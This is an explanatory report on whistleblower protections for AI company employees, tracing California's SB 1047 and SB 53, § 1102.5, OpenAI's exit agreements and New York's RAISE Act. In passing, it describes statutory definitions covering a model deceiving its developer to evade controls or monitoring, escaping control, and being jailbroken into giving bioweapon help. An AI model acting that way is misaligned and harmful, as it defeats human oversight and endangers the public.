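# Whistleblower protections for AI developers' employees in US state and federal frontier AI bills

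## How whistleblower law works, and the gap that AI workers fell into

A whistleblower law forbids employers to punish workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger through legally recognised channels. Since 2024, legislators in several US states and in Congress have proposed such protections for employees of the companies building the most powerful AI systems. These protections are often one section of a frontier AI bill, which puts duties on developers whose models pass a threshold of computing power in training, usually 10^26 operations. The other sections vary. California's SB 53, for example, signed in September 2025, also makes the largest developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, requires serious incidents to be reported to the state, and bans materially false statements about risk, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

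### The default: employment at will

Whistleblower laws are exceptions to at-will employment, which the law presumes in every state except Montana, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). An at-will employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for no reason or for any reason that is not illegal, and the worker may leave just as freely. A company may therefore fire an engineer for raising safety concerns unless a specific rule prohibits it.

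Courts have made a few such rules themselves. The most widely recognised one lets workers sue if their firing violated a clear public policy, which can cover being fired for reporting an employer's crime. Its scope varies by state, and most states consider only policies already written into a constitution or statute. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), says that even with a lawyer's help, workers can rarely predict how a court will treat a particular set of facts. Whistleblower statutes are largely meant to remove that uncertainty.

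### Six parts of a whistleblower statute

Whistleblower statutes differ a great deal, and most of the difference lies in six places.

1. Whom the law protects. Employees nearly always qualify. Some laws add job applicants, interns and volunteers, while others define "employee" so as to leave out independent contractors.
2. What a worker may report. Many laws protect only reports of a broken law. Others also cover dangers, and the older US formula for these is a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which requires no violation and no minimum number of deaths.
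3. What the worker must believe. Good faith asks only whether the reporter honestly believed the report. Reasonable cause to believe asks whether a person with the same information could reasonably have believed it. Neither standard requires the worker to turn out right.
4. Who may receive the report. The usual recipients are government agencies and people inside the company with authority to act. Some laws protect disclosures to the public; under many others, a worker who goes to a journalist gives up protection, however accurate the story.
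5. What the worker can recover. Remedies include reinstatement, back pay and legal fees. Deadlines matter here too: Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the US House of Representatives, gives a range from 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act to three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act for federal employees.
6. Who must prove what. Employers seldom admit to retaliation, so the burden of proof often settles the case.

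### California Labor Code § 1102.5

Most companies that develop frontier models have their headquarters in California, so section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code is the most important existing protection for their staff. It applies to employees in every industry. California enacted it in 1984 and strengthened it in 2003, after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals.

The text, which FindLaw reproduces, protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. The employee may report it to a government or law enforcement agency, a supervisor, a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, or a public body holding an inquiry, but the list does not include journalists. The section also covers people who refuse to take part in an illegal act, people whose employer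 suspects they are about to report, and employees whose relatives blew the whistle.

A worker who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask the court for attorney's fees. The worker also receives any civil penalty, which can be up to $10,000 per violation. LawAI calls that sum meagre compared with a large developer's revenue, but notes that a damages suit could still deter retaliation.

A dispute about paint established how generous California's burden-of-proof rules are to whistleblowers. Wallen Lawson looked after the manufacturer PPG's products in Lowe's hardware stores. According to Lawson, a supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to shades customers had not ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the ethics hotline and refused to take part. PPG stopped the practice but kept the supervisor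 in place, and some months later it fired Lawson, citing poor performance. The trial court applied a three-step test borrowed from discrimination law, whose last step requires the worker to show that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. Lawson lost because he could not show this.

The California Supreme Court ruled in January 2022 that this was the wrong test. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, Justice Kruger (2022) explained that the neighbouring section 1102.6 sets its own test. The worker must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment, and can succeed even if legitimate reasons also contributed. The employer must then prove, by the much stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. The change of test could decide the case for an AI researcher with a middling performance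 review and a record of awkward memos.

The weaknesses of § 1102.5 are mostly in its coverage. It protects employees but not contractors, although LawAI observes that frontier companies often rely on contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws). It does not stop an employer from acting against an employee for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a developer could try to claim that much of what a safety tester knows is a trade secret. It bars any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents reporting but does not mention contracts. LawAI thinks similar wording in an early draft of SB 53 probably did not cover a nondisclosure agreement with an individual worker. Most importantly, the report must concern a violation of law. New York's general whistleblower statute is broader on this point and also covers contractors, but it offers little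 help to an employee in San Francisco.

### The federal patchwork

Congress has passed whistleblower laws for private companies one industry or subject at a time, usually after something went wrong there, and has never passed a general one. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, enforces more than 20 of these laws, covering airlines, nuclear plants, pipelines, railroads, food safety and securities, among others. None is specific to AI. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds notes that technology workers have no dedicated statute, so they must try to fit their complaints into laws written for something else.

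The two federal laws most likely to protect AI workers are narrow. The Occupational Safety and Health Act protects employees who file workplace safety complaints. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may cover AI staff at publicly traded companies, but only when the disclosure involves securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. OpenAI was not publicly traded in 2024.

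Congress has sometimes protected workers who report a danger without alleging that anyone broke the law. Railroad workers can report hazardous conditions, and federal employees can report a substantial and specific danger to the public. A government scientist who warned that an AI model was dangerous could invoke that standard, but an OpenAI engineer who gave the same warning could not.

Trade secret law has a similar limit. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who pass a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, but only when they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

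LawAI gives an example of a report that existing law may not protect. A company finds in testing that its new model, with a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round the safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. A tester reports this to the government, and the company fires the tester. The tester is an employee, has good evidence and went to a proper recipient, but § 1102.5 does not apply unless the release broke some law. No federal industry law clearly fits either, and whether a public policy claim succeeded would depend on the court.

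The boundaries of the gap are unclear. Since § 1102.5 requires only reasonable cause, the tester could be mistaken about the law and still win. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) discuss a comparable case about cyberattacks and concede that, because some US criminal statutes are very broad, a creative prosecutor might win a conviction after a disaster. But the worker has to decide beforehand, with a job at stake, whether to rely on a legal theory that somebody might construct later. Bullock and Arnold expect this problem to recur with new technology, and cite Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999, as a precedent. By the time courts had settled whether Napster was legal, successors with slightly different designs had appeared, and the Supreme Court did not rule against those until 2005.

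### OpenAI's exit agreements

Few people outside employment law paid attention to any of this until May 2024. On 17 May, the news site Vox described the exit agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff (quoted in Willison, 2024). The agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

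Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, refused to sign the non-disparagement clause when he resigned two years later. His refusal put about $2 million of equity at risk, according to TIME, or roughly $1.7 million, according to Ben Gantt of the labour law blog OnLabor. Kokotajlo remained under confidentiality obligations that limited what he could say.

OpenAI retreated within a week. In a statement reprinted by the blog Pixel Envy, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. Vox then obtained company documents showing that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity condition, Gizmodo reported. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their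 vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the non-disparagement clause and promised to drop it from future exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release did not cover agreements in which the promise not to disparage was mutual.

OpenAI's retreat changed only its own contracts. As Bullock and Arnold point out, the law still allowed any developer to propose such terms. A court might well refuse to enforce such a clause against a genuine whistleblower, but the prospect of a lawsuit can still keep people quiet.

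### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar, Neel Nanda, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler signed by name, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

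The signatories argued that AI companies know much more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, and have only weak obligations to share this information. They said that until governments oversee these companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, yet confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking to anyone but the company. Ordinary whistleblower protection did not solve the problem because it "focus[es] on illegal activity", and many of the risks that concerned the signatories were not yet regulated.

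The signatories addressed their demands to the companies and did not call for a statute. They asked for four commitments:

- The company will not make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism over risk, and will not retaliate for such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
- It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
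- It will support a culture of open criticism and let these people raise concerns with the public as well, provided that they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against those who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

In the last commitment, the signatories asked that workers remain free to go public until an adequate anonymous process existed, but accepted that workers should use that process first once it did. Legislators have been much more willing to adopt the earlier demands than this one. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, but neither it nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the leading federal bill, expressly protects a worker who goes to the press.

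### Washington takes an interest

In a letter dated 1 July, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to act against the company's nondisclosure agreements. According to Aaron Nicodemus's summary of their claims in Compliance Week, the agreements discouraged staff from reporting securities violations, made them give up whistleblower awards and required them to tell the company about contacts with regulators. The choice of agency shows how few federal options the whistleblowers had. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that they wanted an investigation into whether OpenAI had illegally stopped workers from speaking about the risks of its technology. The rule available to them, however, protects reports to a securities regulator.

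Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had campaigned against restrictive nondisclosure agreements for over a decade, obtained a copy. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling employees' disclosures to regulators, and asked for answers to three questions by 15 August. The first was whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions and could supply the new text. The second was how many requests employees had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had allowed them. The third was how many SEC investigations the company had faced in that time, and what came of them.

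A week later two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, also sent OpenAI a letter. They asked about its whistleblower protections to judge whether federal intervention might be necessary, according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024). Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. By then California's legislature had passed a frontier AI bill with a whistleblower section, and the governor had vetoed it.

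## Bill texts in California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, combined whistleblower clauses with a much larger set of safety duties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, at first as a single sentence declaring an intention to legislate on frontier models. On 27 February he added SB 1047's whistleblower section and its plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. By July the bill also included the transparency duties now associated with it. The legislature amended the bill seven times, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), before Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

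This section compares four versions from the main stages of the two bills. The first is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed in August 2024 with whistleblower clauses in section 22607. SB 53's January version was only one sentence, with nothing to compare, so the second is the 27 February text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The third is the 8 July draft, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July. The fourth is the signed law, also published as *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code.

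| | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53, 27 February 2025 | SB 53, 8 July 2025 | SB 53 as signed, 29 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the law protects | All employees; corporate officers; contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | The same groups | Employees and contractors; a separate gag ban for outside organisations that work on risk | Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
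| What a worker may report | A breach of the bill's safety duties; an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A critical risk; false or misleading statements about managing it | A catastrophic risk; a breach of the bill's transparency duties | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk; a breach of the transparency duties |
| What the worker must believe | Reasonable cause; good faith for the internal channel | The same | The same | The same |
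| Who may receive the report | Attorney General; Labor Commissioner | Attorney General; federal authorities; a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | The February list, plus anyone with authority over the employee | The July list, but the colleague must also be a covered employee |
| What the worker can recover | Injunctions; the Attorney General can sue for penalties and damages | Injunctions; attorney's fees | The same | The same |
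| Who must prove what | No rule of its own | Worker shows a contributing factor; employer must answer with clear and convincing evidence | The same | The same |

SB 53's February draft improved on SB 1047's remedies and burden of proof, and later amendments kept those improvements. Legislators narrowed the whistleblower protections mostly in September 2025, when they changed who qualifies and which dangers are covered.

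### Who counts as an employee

The words "assessing, managing, or addressing" appear in both SB 1047 and the signed SB 53, with opposite effects.

SB 1047 gave "employee" a general Labor Code meaning, which covered everyone on the developer's payroll, from engineers to recruiters, whatever their duties. The bill extended the term to corporate officers, and to contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm" from the models it covered. Only the contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers had to show a connection with risk work.

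The February draft of SB 53 kept this wording almost unchanged, including references to "critical harm" and "covered models", which the new bill did not define. The draft also defined "contractor or subcontractor" in a way that suits a law for punishing firms better than one for protecting people. The definition covered a firm, its responsible managing officer, and any managers whom the Labor Commissioner had found personally responsible for wilful violations. It is unclear how it would have applied to a freelance tester.

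According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, by July the bill had a separate clause for outside organisations that helped a developer assess, manage or address catastrophic risk. The developer could not use a policy or contract to stop these organisations or their employees from taking concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. As the committee described it, the clause did not ban retaliation. Outsiders were still covered on the basis of their work on risk.

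SB 53, as signed, defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The new section does not cover the developer's other employees, however much they know. SB 1047 had applied similar wording to outside advisers, but they only had to be "involved with" risk work, not "responsible for" it. The California Legislature did not define "responsible" or list any job titles.

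The definition therefore depends on what a critical safety incident is. For the whistleblower chapter, it is any of these:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), alters them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death, injury or property damage;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
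- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The definition is based on an employee's responsibility for the risk of an incident, whether or not one has occurred, so it can include a tester whose models have never harmed anyone.

### The removal of contractors

Legislators most likely removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections on 5 September 2025, eight days before the bill's final vote. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an Assembly floor analysis of the 2 September version, describes protections for "employees and contractors". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the 5 September version written for a hearing on 11 September, reports that recent amendments had removed contractors.

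The floor analysis is imperfect evidence for the date. In places it still uses the February term "critical risk", which suggests that it reuses older passages, and the sentence about contractors could be one of them. If so, the change might date from the amendments of 2 September. Either way, contractors were removed after the July draft and before the Assembly voted on 12 September.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal among about a dozen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Others include dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee stated that third-party contractors such as red-teamers and auditors would have no protection under the section. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* similarly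 reports that Wiener made or agreed to the narrowing amendments while bargaining with industry in the final weeks.

Neither source contains an argument specifically against protecting contractors. The committee printed a joint letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed having a special whistleblower section at all, but they wrote it after the amendments of 5 September, when contractors were no longer at issue.

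### From "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk"

All four versions protect reports of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking. SB 1047 explicitly allowed an employee to report an unreasonable risk of critical harm "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". SB 53 lists danger and violation as alternatives, so a report of either is protected.

The sponsors, the advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, explained why they wanted this in a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) reprinted in April. They argued that a safety hazard in an established industry usually breaks some existing rule, so existing law protects the worker who reports it, but that AI companies had few rules to break. They therefore described the bill as extending much the same protection to workers who report serious catastrophic risks or false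 statements about safety. The committee had received no opposition by then.

How large must the danger be? The figure changed twice:

- SB 1047, August 2024: "mass casualties", with no number, or in some cases at least $500 million in damage.
- SB 53, 27 February and 27 March 2025: death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- SB 53, 8 July 2025: still more than 100 people or $1 billion.
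- SB 53, 2 September 2025: more than 50 people or $1 billion.
- SB 53 as signed: the same as on 2 September.

SB 1047 used the term "critical harm," which covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and either mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The last category was other grave harms of comparable severity.

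SB 53 replaced this in February with "critical risk", a foreseeable and material risk of harm from a weapon of the same kinds, a cyberattack, criminal conduct by a model with limited human intervention, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The definition had a casualty figure but no category for comparable harms. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) as amended on 27 March kept the whole definition.

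The July text changed the term to "catastrophic risk" and required only that the developer's activities would "materially contribute" to the deaths or damage, where the February text had required them to "result in" it. The harm could arise from a single incident, or from a scheme or course of conduct.

The signed definition keeps "materially contribute" and halves the number of casualties. On those two points it is easier for a worker to satisfy than the February one. Other changes work against the worker:

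- All the harm must come from a single incident. Schemes and courses of conduct no longer count.
- A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. The July text also covered a model that could assist in an attack, which would include helping human hackers.
- The list of crimes shrank to murder, assault, extortion and theft.
- The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form, from lawful federal activity, and from other software to whose harm the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of shares is not property damage.

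The September committee analysis lists the narrower definitions and the new exclusions among the responses to opponents. It does not list the lower casualty figure, which widened the definition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection linked the remaining routes to advice from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom had convened after the veto. The group had recommended focusing on risks beyond those society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. In the committee's view, each listed capability would once have required an expert.

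The danger test also changed. In July a worker could report that the developer's activities "pose a catastrophic risk". By 5 September the worker needed reasonable cause to believe that the activities posed a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The new phrase closely resembles the older American standard, but SB 53 keeps the catastrophic risk requirement as well, so a specific and substantial danger doesn't qualify if it falls short of the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion.

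Industry groups still thought the test too vague. In a letter printed with the 2 September floor analysis, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, objected that the definition left too much to the interpretation of whistleblowers and regulators. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies made the same complaint about "specific and substantial danger" in a joint letter, and argued that researchers often disagree about what is risky in experimental work. They wrote that existing whistleblower law is deliberately tied to illegal acts so that everyone can see where the line is, which is a fair description of § 1102.5. They also cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protection for people who report safety dangers, but that act's whistleblower clause concerns fraud and securities rules.

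SB 53's transparency chapter defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models, which must pass the computing threshold. Its whistleblower provisions, in the Labor Code, refer instead to foundation models, which have no such threshold. They therefore protect a covered employee at a frontier developer who reports a catastrophic risk from one of the company's smaller models. SB 1047 had likewise protected reports about models below its own thresholds.

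### The ban on gagging rules

Section 1107.1 forbids every frontier developer, large or not, to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" any rule, regulation, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. It also forbids retaliation against a covered employee for making such a disclosure.

SB 1047 prohibited developers from blocking disclosures through the terms and conditions of employment. The February draft of SB 53 instead used the wording of § 1102.5, "rule, regulation, or policy". LawAI doubted that this wording would cover an individual nondisclosure agreement. By July the bill mentioned contracts, and later versions kept the reference.

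The sponsors' April letter had explained that broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements could stop an employee from taking a safety concern to the government. The signed law also fills part of the gap in § 1102.5 by barring frontier developers from entering into contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a disclosure protected by that section. The clause does not protect staff outside the definition of "covered employee".

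### Where a protected report can go

SB 1047's ban on retaliation named only two recipients, the Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner. SB 53 dropped the Labor Commissioner and added federal authorities, along with people inside the company. The signed list has four entries:

- the Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the covered employee;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

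In the February and July drafts, the colleague in the last entry could be any employee with that authority. Under the September change, a covered employee can report to a manager in their reporting line whatever that manager's job, but to a compliance officer outside that line only if the officer is also a covered employee. No version lists as recipients journalists, the public, or the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency to which developers must report critical safety incidents.

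Employees may use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. Hotline staff must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review and refer the call to the appropriate authority.

The two bills also differ on what the state may do with a report it receives. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General or Labor Commissioner publish a complaint, with redactions, if either concluded that this served the public interest. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law. The Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must also produce an annual report of anonymised and aggregated information about employees' reports.

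### Notice and the anonymous internal channel

A frontier developer must give covered employees clear notice of their whistleblower rights. The California Legislature specified two ways to do this. The developer can keep a notice on display in every workplace, give new covered employees an equivalent notice, and periodically send one to covered employees who work remotely. Or it can send every covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure that each of them acknowledges it.

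SB 53 requires only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, to provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. As with outside reports, employees can report either a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the transparency chapter. They need only a good-faith belief to use the internal channel, but the main clause's protections against gagging and retaliation require reasonable cause.

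After receiving a report, the company must:

- update the person who made it every month on the status of the investigation and on what the company has done in response;
- share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses.

SB 53 takes its monthly and quarterly duties from SB 1047, which would have created a broader reporting channel. Employees of contractors and subcontractors could also have used it, and reports could have covered violations of any law or a failure to tell employees about known risks. SB 1047 would also have required developers to keep the records for at least seven years, which SB 53 does not.

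The sponsors gave two reasons for an internal reporting channel. Employees who fear dismissal may not want to approach a supervisor, and a company that hears about a danger early can fix it without government involvement. They added that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes, so the bill would turn an emerging norm into law.

### Going to court

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The new section in SB 53 uses the same two-step burden of proof that the California Supreme Court applied in *Lawson*, so the employee does not have to show that the developer's stated reason was a pretext. SB 1047's whistleblower section had no such rule, although it left § 1102.5 and its remedies intact.

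Because lawsuits take time and a dismissed employee may need help within weeks, the law allows a covered employee to petition the superior court for a temporary order. The petitioner can file in a county where the violation allegedly happened, or where the person accused of it lives or does business, and must notify that person. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. In deciding whether an order is just and proper, the court must consider both the harm to the petitioner and the chilling effect on other covered employees.

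A temporary order lasts until a court or agency has decided the underlying complaint, unless the court sets another date. An appeal ordinarily suspends a court's order in California, but under SB 53 an injunction against a developer stays in force while the developer appeals. The developer can still discipline or dismiss the employee for conduct unrelated to the claim.

A court may award reasonable attorney's fees to a plaintiff who wins. The section does not list damages, back pay or reinstatement, but its remedies add to those available under other state laws, including § 1102.5. SB 53's $1 million civil penalty applies to breaches of the transparency chapter, not to retaliation. According to the floor analysis, the Assembly Appropriations Committee found that the early September draft did not clearly specify who would enforce the whistleblower provisions.

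### What other employees gained

Most of a frontier developer's staff are not covered employees, but SB 53 helps them indirectly because its transparency chapter interacts with § 1102.5.

Section 1102.5 covers staff in any job but only reports of lawbreaking, and before SB 53 there were few statutes about catastrophic AI risk to break. The transparency chapter created several duties, and a breach of any of them is now a violation of state law. Large frontier developers must:

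- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and comply with it;
- publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model;
- send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company.

All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must publish a basic report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

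Suppose a sales engineer learns that a large developer skipped a test promised in its published framework. The engineer is probably not responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, and so cannot rely on § 1107.1. But if the engineer has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke its own framework, § 1102.5 protects a report to a government agency or a supervisor, and the engineer does not have to show that 50 people might die. The California Legislature confirmed this in a clause preserving the right of employees who are not covered employees to report violations under § 1102.5. The clause also applies to violations of the whistleblower chapter itself, so a colleague who sees a developer punish a covered employee for a protected disclosure can report the retaliation.

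The duty to comply with a published framework also addresses a problem that the governor's working group raised in June 2025. A company might release a model without following its own safety policy, which would create a clear risk but break no law. The group suggested that legislators consider protecting a broader range of reports, perhaps by drawing on the idea of good faith. SB 53's whistleblower clauses were already in print by then, and they kept the stricter standard of reasonable cause for reports to the government. However, a large developer that fails to follow its safety policy now violates the law if that policy is part of its published framework.

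The extent of this protection depends partly on what a developer promises in its framework. The law lists the subjects that a framework must address but sets no specific standard for how safe a model must be. Employees therefore have more to report if their developer makes detailed promises than if it writes in generalities. A developer can also change a promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law does not require a framework from frontier developers below the revenue threshold, so their employees must rely on the shorter list of duties that applies to every frontier developer. Contractors are not protected when they report a broken promise under § 1102.5, which covers only employees.

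## Bill texts in other states: New York, Illinois, Utah and Michigan

By mid-2026, only New York and Illinois had followed California in enacting frontier AI laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois copied most of the whistleblower section of California's SB 53 word for word. New York borrowed much of the rest of SB 53 but not that section, having already deleted a similar one from its own bill. In Utah, a Republican legislator proposed protections stronger than California's in several ways, but the White House opposed the bill and it never reached a vote.

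Leaving out a whistleblower section matters less for workers in New York than it would have in California, because New York's general whistleblower law, like Illinois's, already protects reports of a substantial and specific danger. California's § 1102.5 protects only reports of lawbreaking, so SB 53 had much to add.

### How New York lost its employee section

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 5 March 2025. Section 1422 of the introduced text, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), resembled SB 1047. It protected all of a large developer's employees and corporate officers, as well as any contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who were "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm".

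Bores drafted the contractor clause more carefully than Wiener had in California. SB 53's February 2025 draft left it unclear whether a freelance tester counted as a contractor. The RAISE Act's definition plainly covered freelancers, because it included any person who did risk work on a large developer's behalf, alone or through others. The ban on retaliation also applied to the developer's contractors, so a company hired to test a model would apparently have broken the law if it punished its own staff for reporting what they found.

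The section protected employees who reported a developer if they had reasonable cause to believe that its activities posed an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, whether or not it had broken any law. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Employees could report to the developer or to the Attorney General. The section did not mention federal agencies or require an anonymous internal channel, and it did not protect employees who reported only that a developer had breached the bill's other duties.

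The remedies were modest. An employee could ask a court for a temporary or preliminary order. The Attorney General could sue for a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, which would go to the employee who suffered the retaliation.

None of this is in the "B" print of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the legislature passed in June 2025. Assembly committees had amended the bill twice by then, and the amendments also removed a requirement for annual independent audits. According to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, Bores said the employee section was dropped because his office believed that New York Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct.

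Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) gives a different date for the removal, stating that the employee section was in the act Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and that amendments signed on 27 March 2026 took it out. This is almost certainly a mistake. Cooley also attributes the audit requirement to the December law, but both provisions appear in the March 2025 text and not in the "B" print. The replacement act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, identifies the "B" print as the law it repeals, so Hochul never signed a version with an employee section.

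Legislators had another chance to include whistleblower protections in 2026, when they rewrote the act along the lines of SB 53. They adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, its $500 million revenue threshold, and its requirements for a published framework and transparency reports, in places nearly verbatim. None of the new article's ten sections concerns employees.

### New York Labor Law § 740

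Bores was relying on section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which applies to employers of every size and in every industry. Before the legislature rewrote it in 2021, the law protected workers only if they reported an actual violation of law that either created a substantial and specific danger to the public or amounted to healthcare fraud, according to Nixon Peabody's *New York expands protections for whistleblowers* (2021). A worker who made a reasonable mistake about the law could lose protection.

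Section 740 now protects a worker who reasonably believes that an employer's activity, policy or practice either breaks a law, rule or regulation or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger doesn't have to involve lawbreaking, and there is no minimum number of deaths.

The 2021 amendments also extended the law to former employees and independent contractors, as JD Supra reported. The statute defines an employee as an individual, according to the text reprinted in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the labor law and the civil service law* (2025), a bill proposing further changes. A freelance red-teamer can therefore qualify, but a testing company cannot claim protection for itself if a developer cancels its contract.

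A worker can report to a supervisor or a public body. Pospis Law's *Proposed Amendments to New York’s Whistleblower Law Pass Senate and Assembly* (2021) reproduces the new wording, which applies "whether or not within the scope of the employee's job duties". This phrase particularly helps safety staff, because without it a developer might argue that a tester who reported an alarming result was only doing their job and so was not a whistleblower.

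Section 740 also covers people who take part in an investigation, object to the conduct, or refuse to join in it. Workers may still have to notify their employer before going to a public body, although the 2021 amendments relaxed that duty.

The remedies in New York's amended whistleblower law go well beyond those in the deleted RAISE Act section. According to Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments*, a worker has two years to sue and a right to a jury trial, and the remedies include front pay (compensation for future earnings), a $10,000 civil penalty and punitive damages.

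Bores's explanation therefore holds up for most employees. Section 740 protects more kinds of report than the deleted section did, allows reports to more public bodies and gives workers a stronger right to sue. It also covers a wider range of reports than SB 53, which requires a danger to result from a catastrophic risk. New York's frontier law lacks whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, but workers in the state still have considerable protection.

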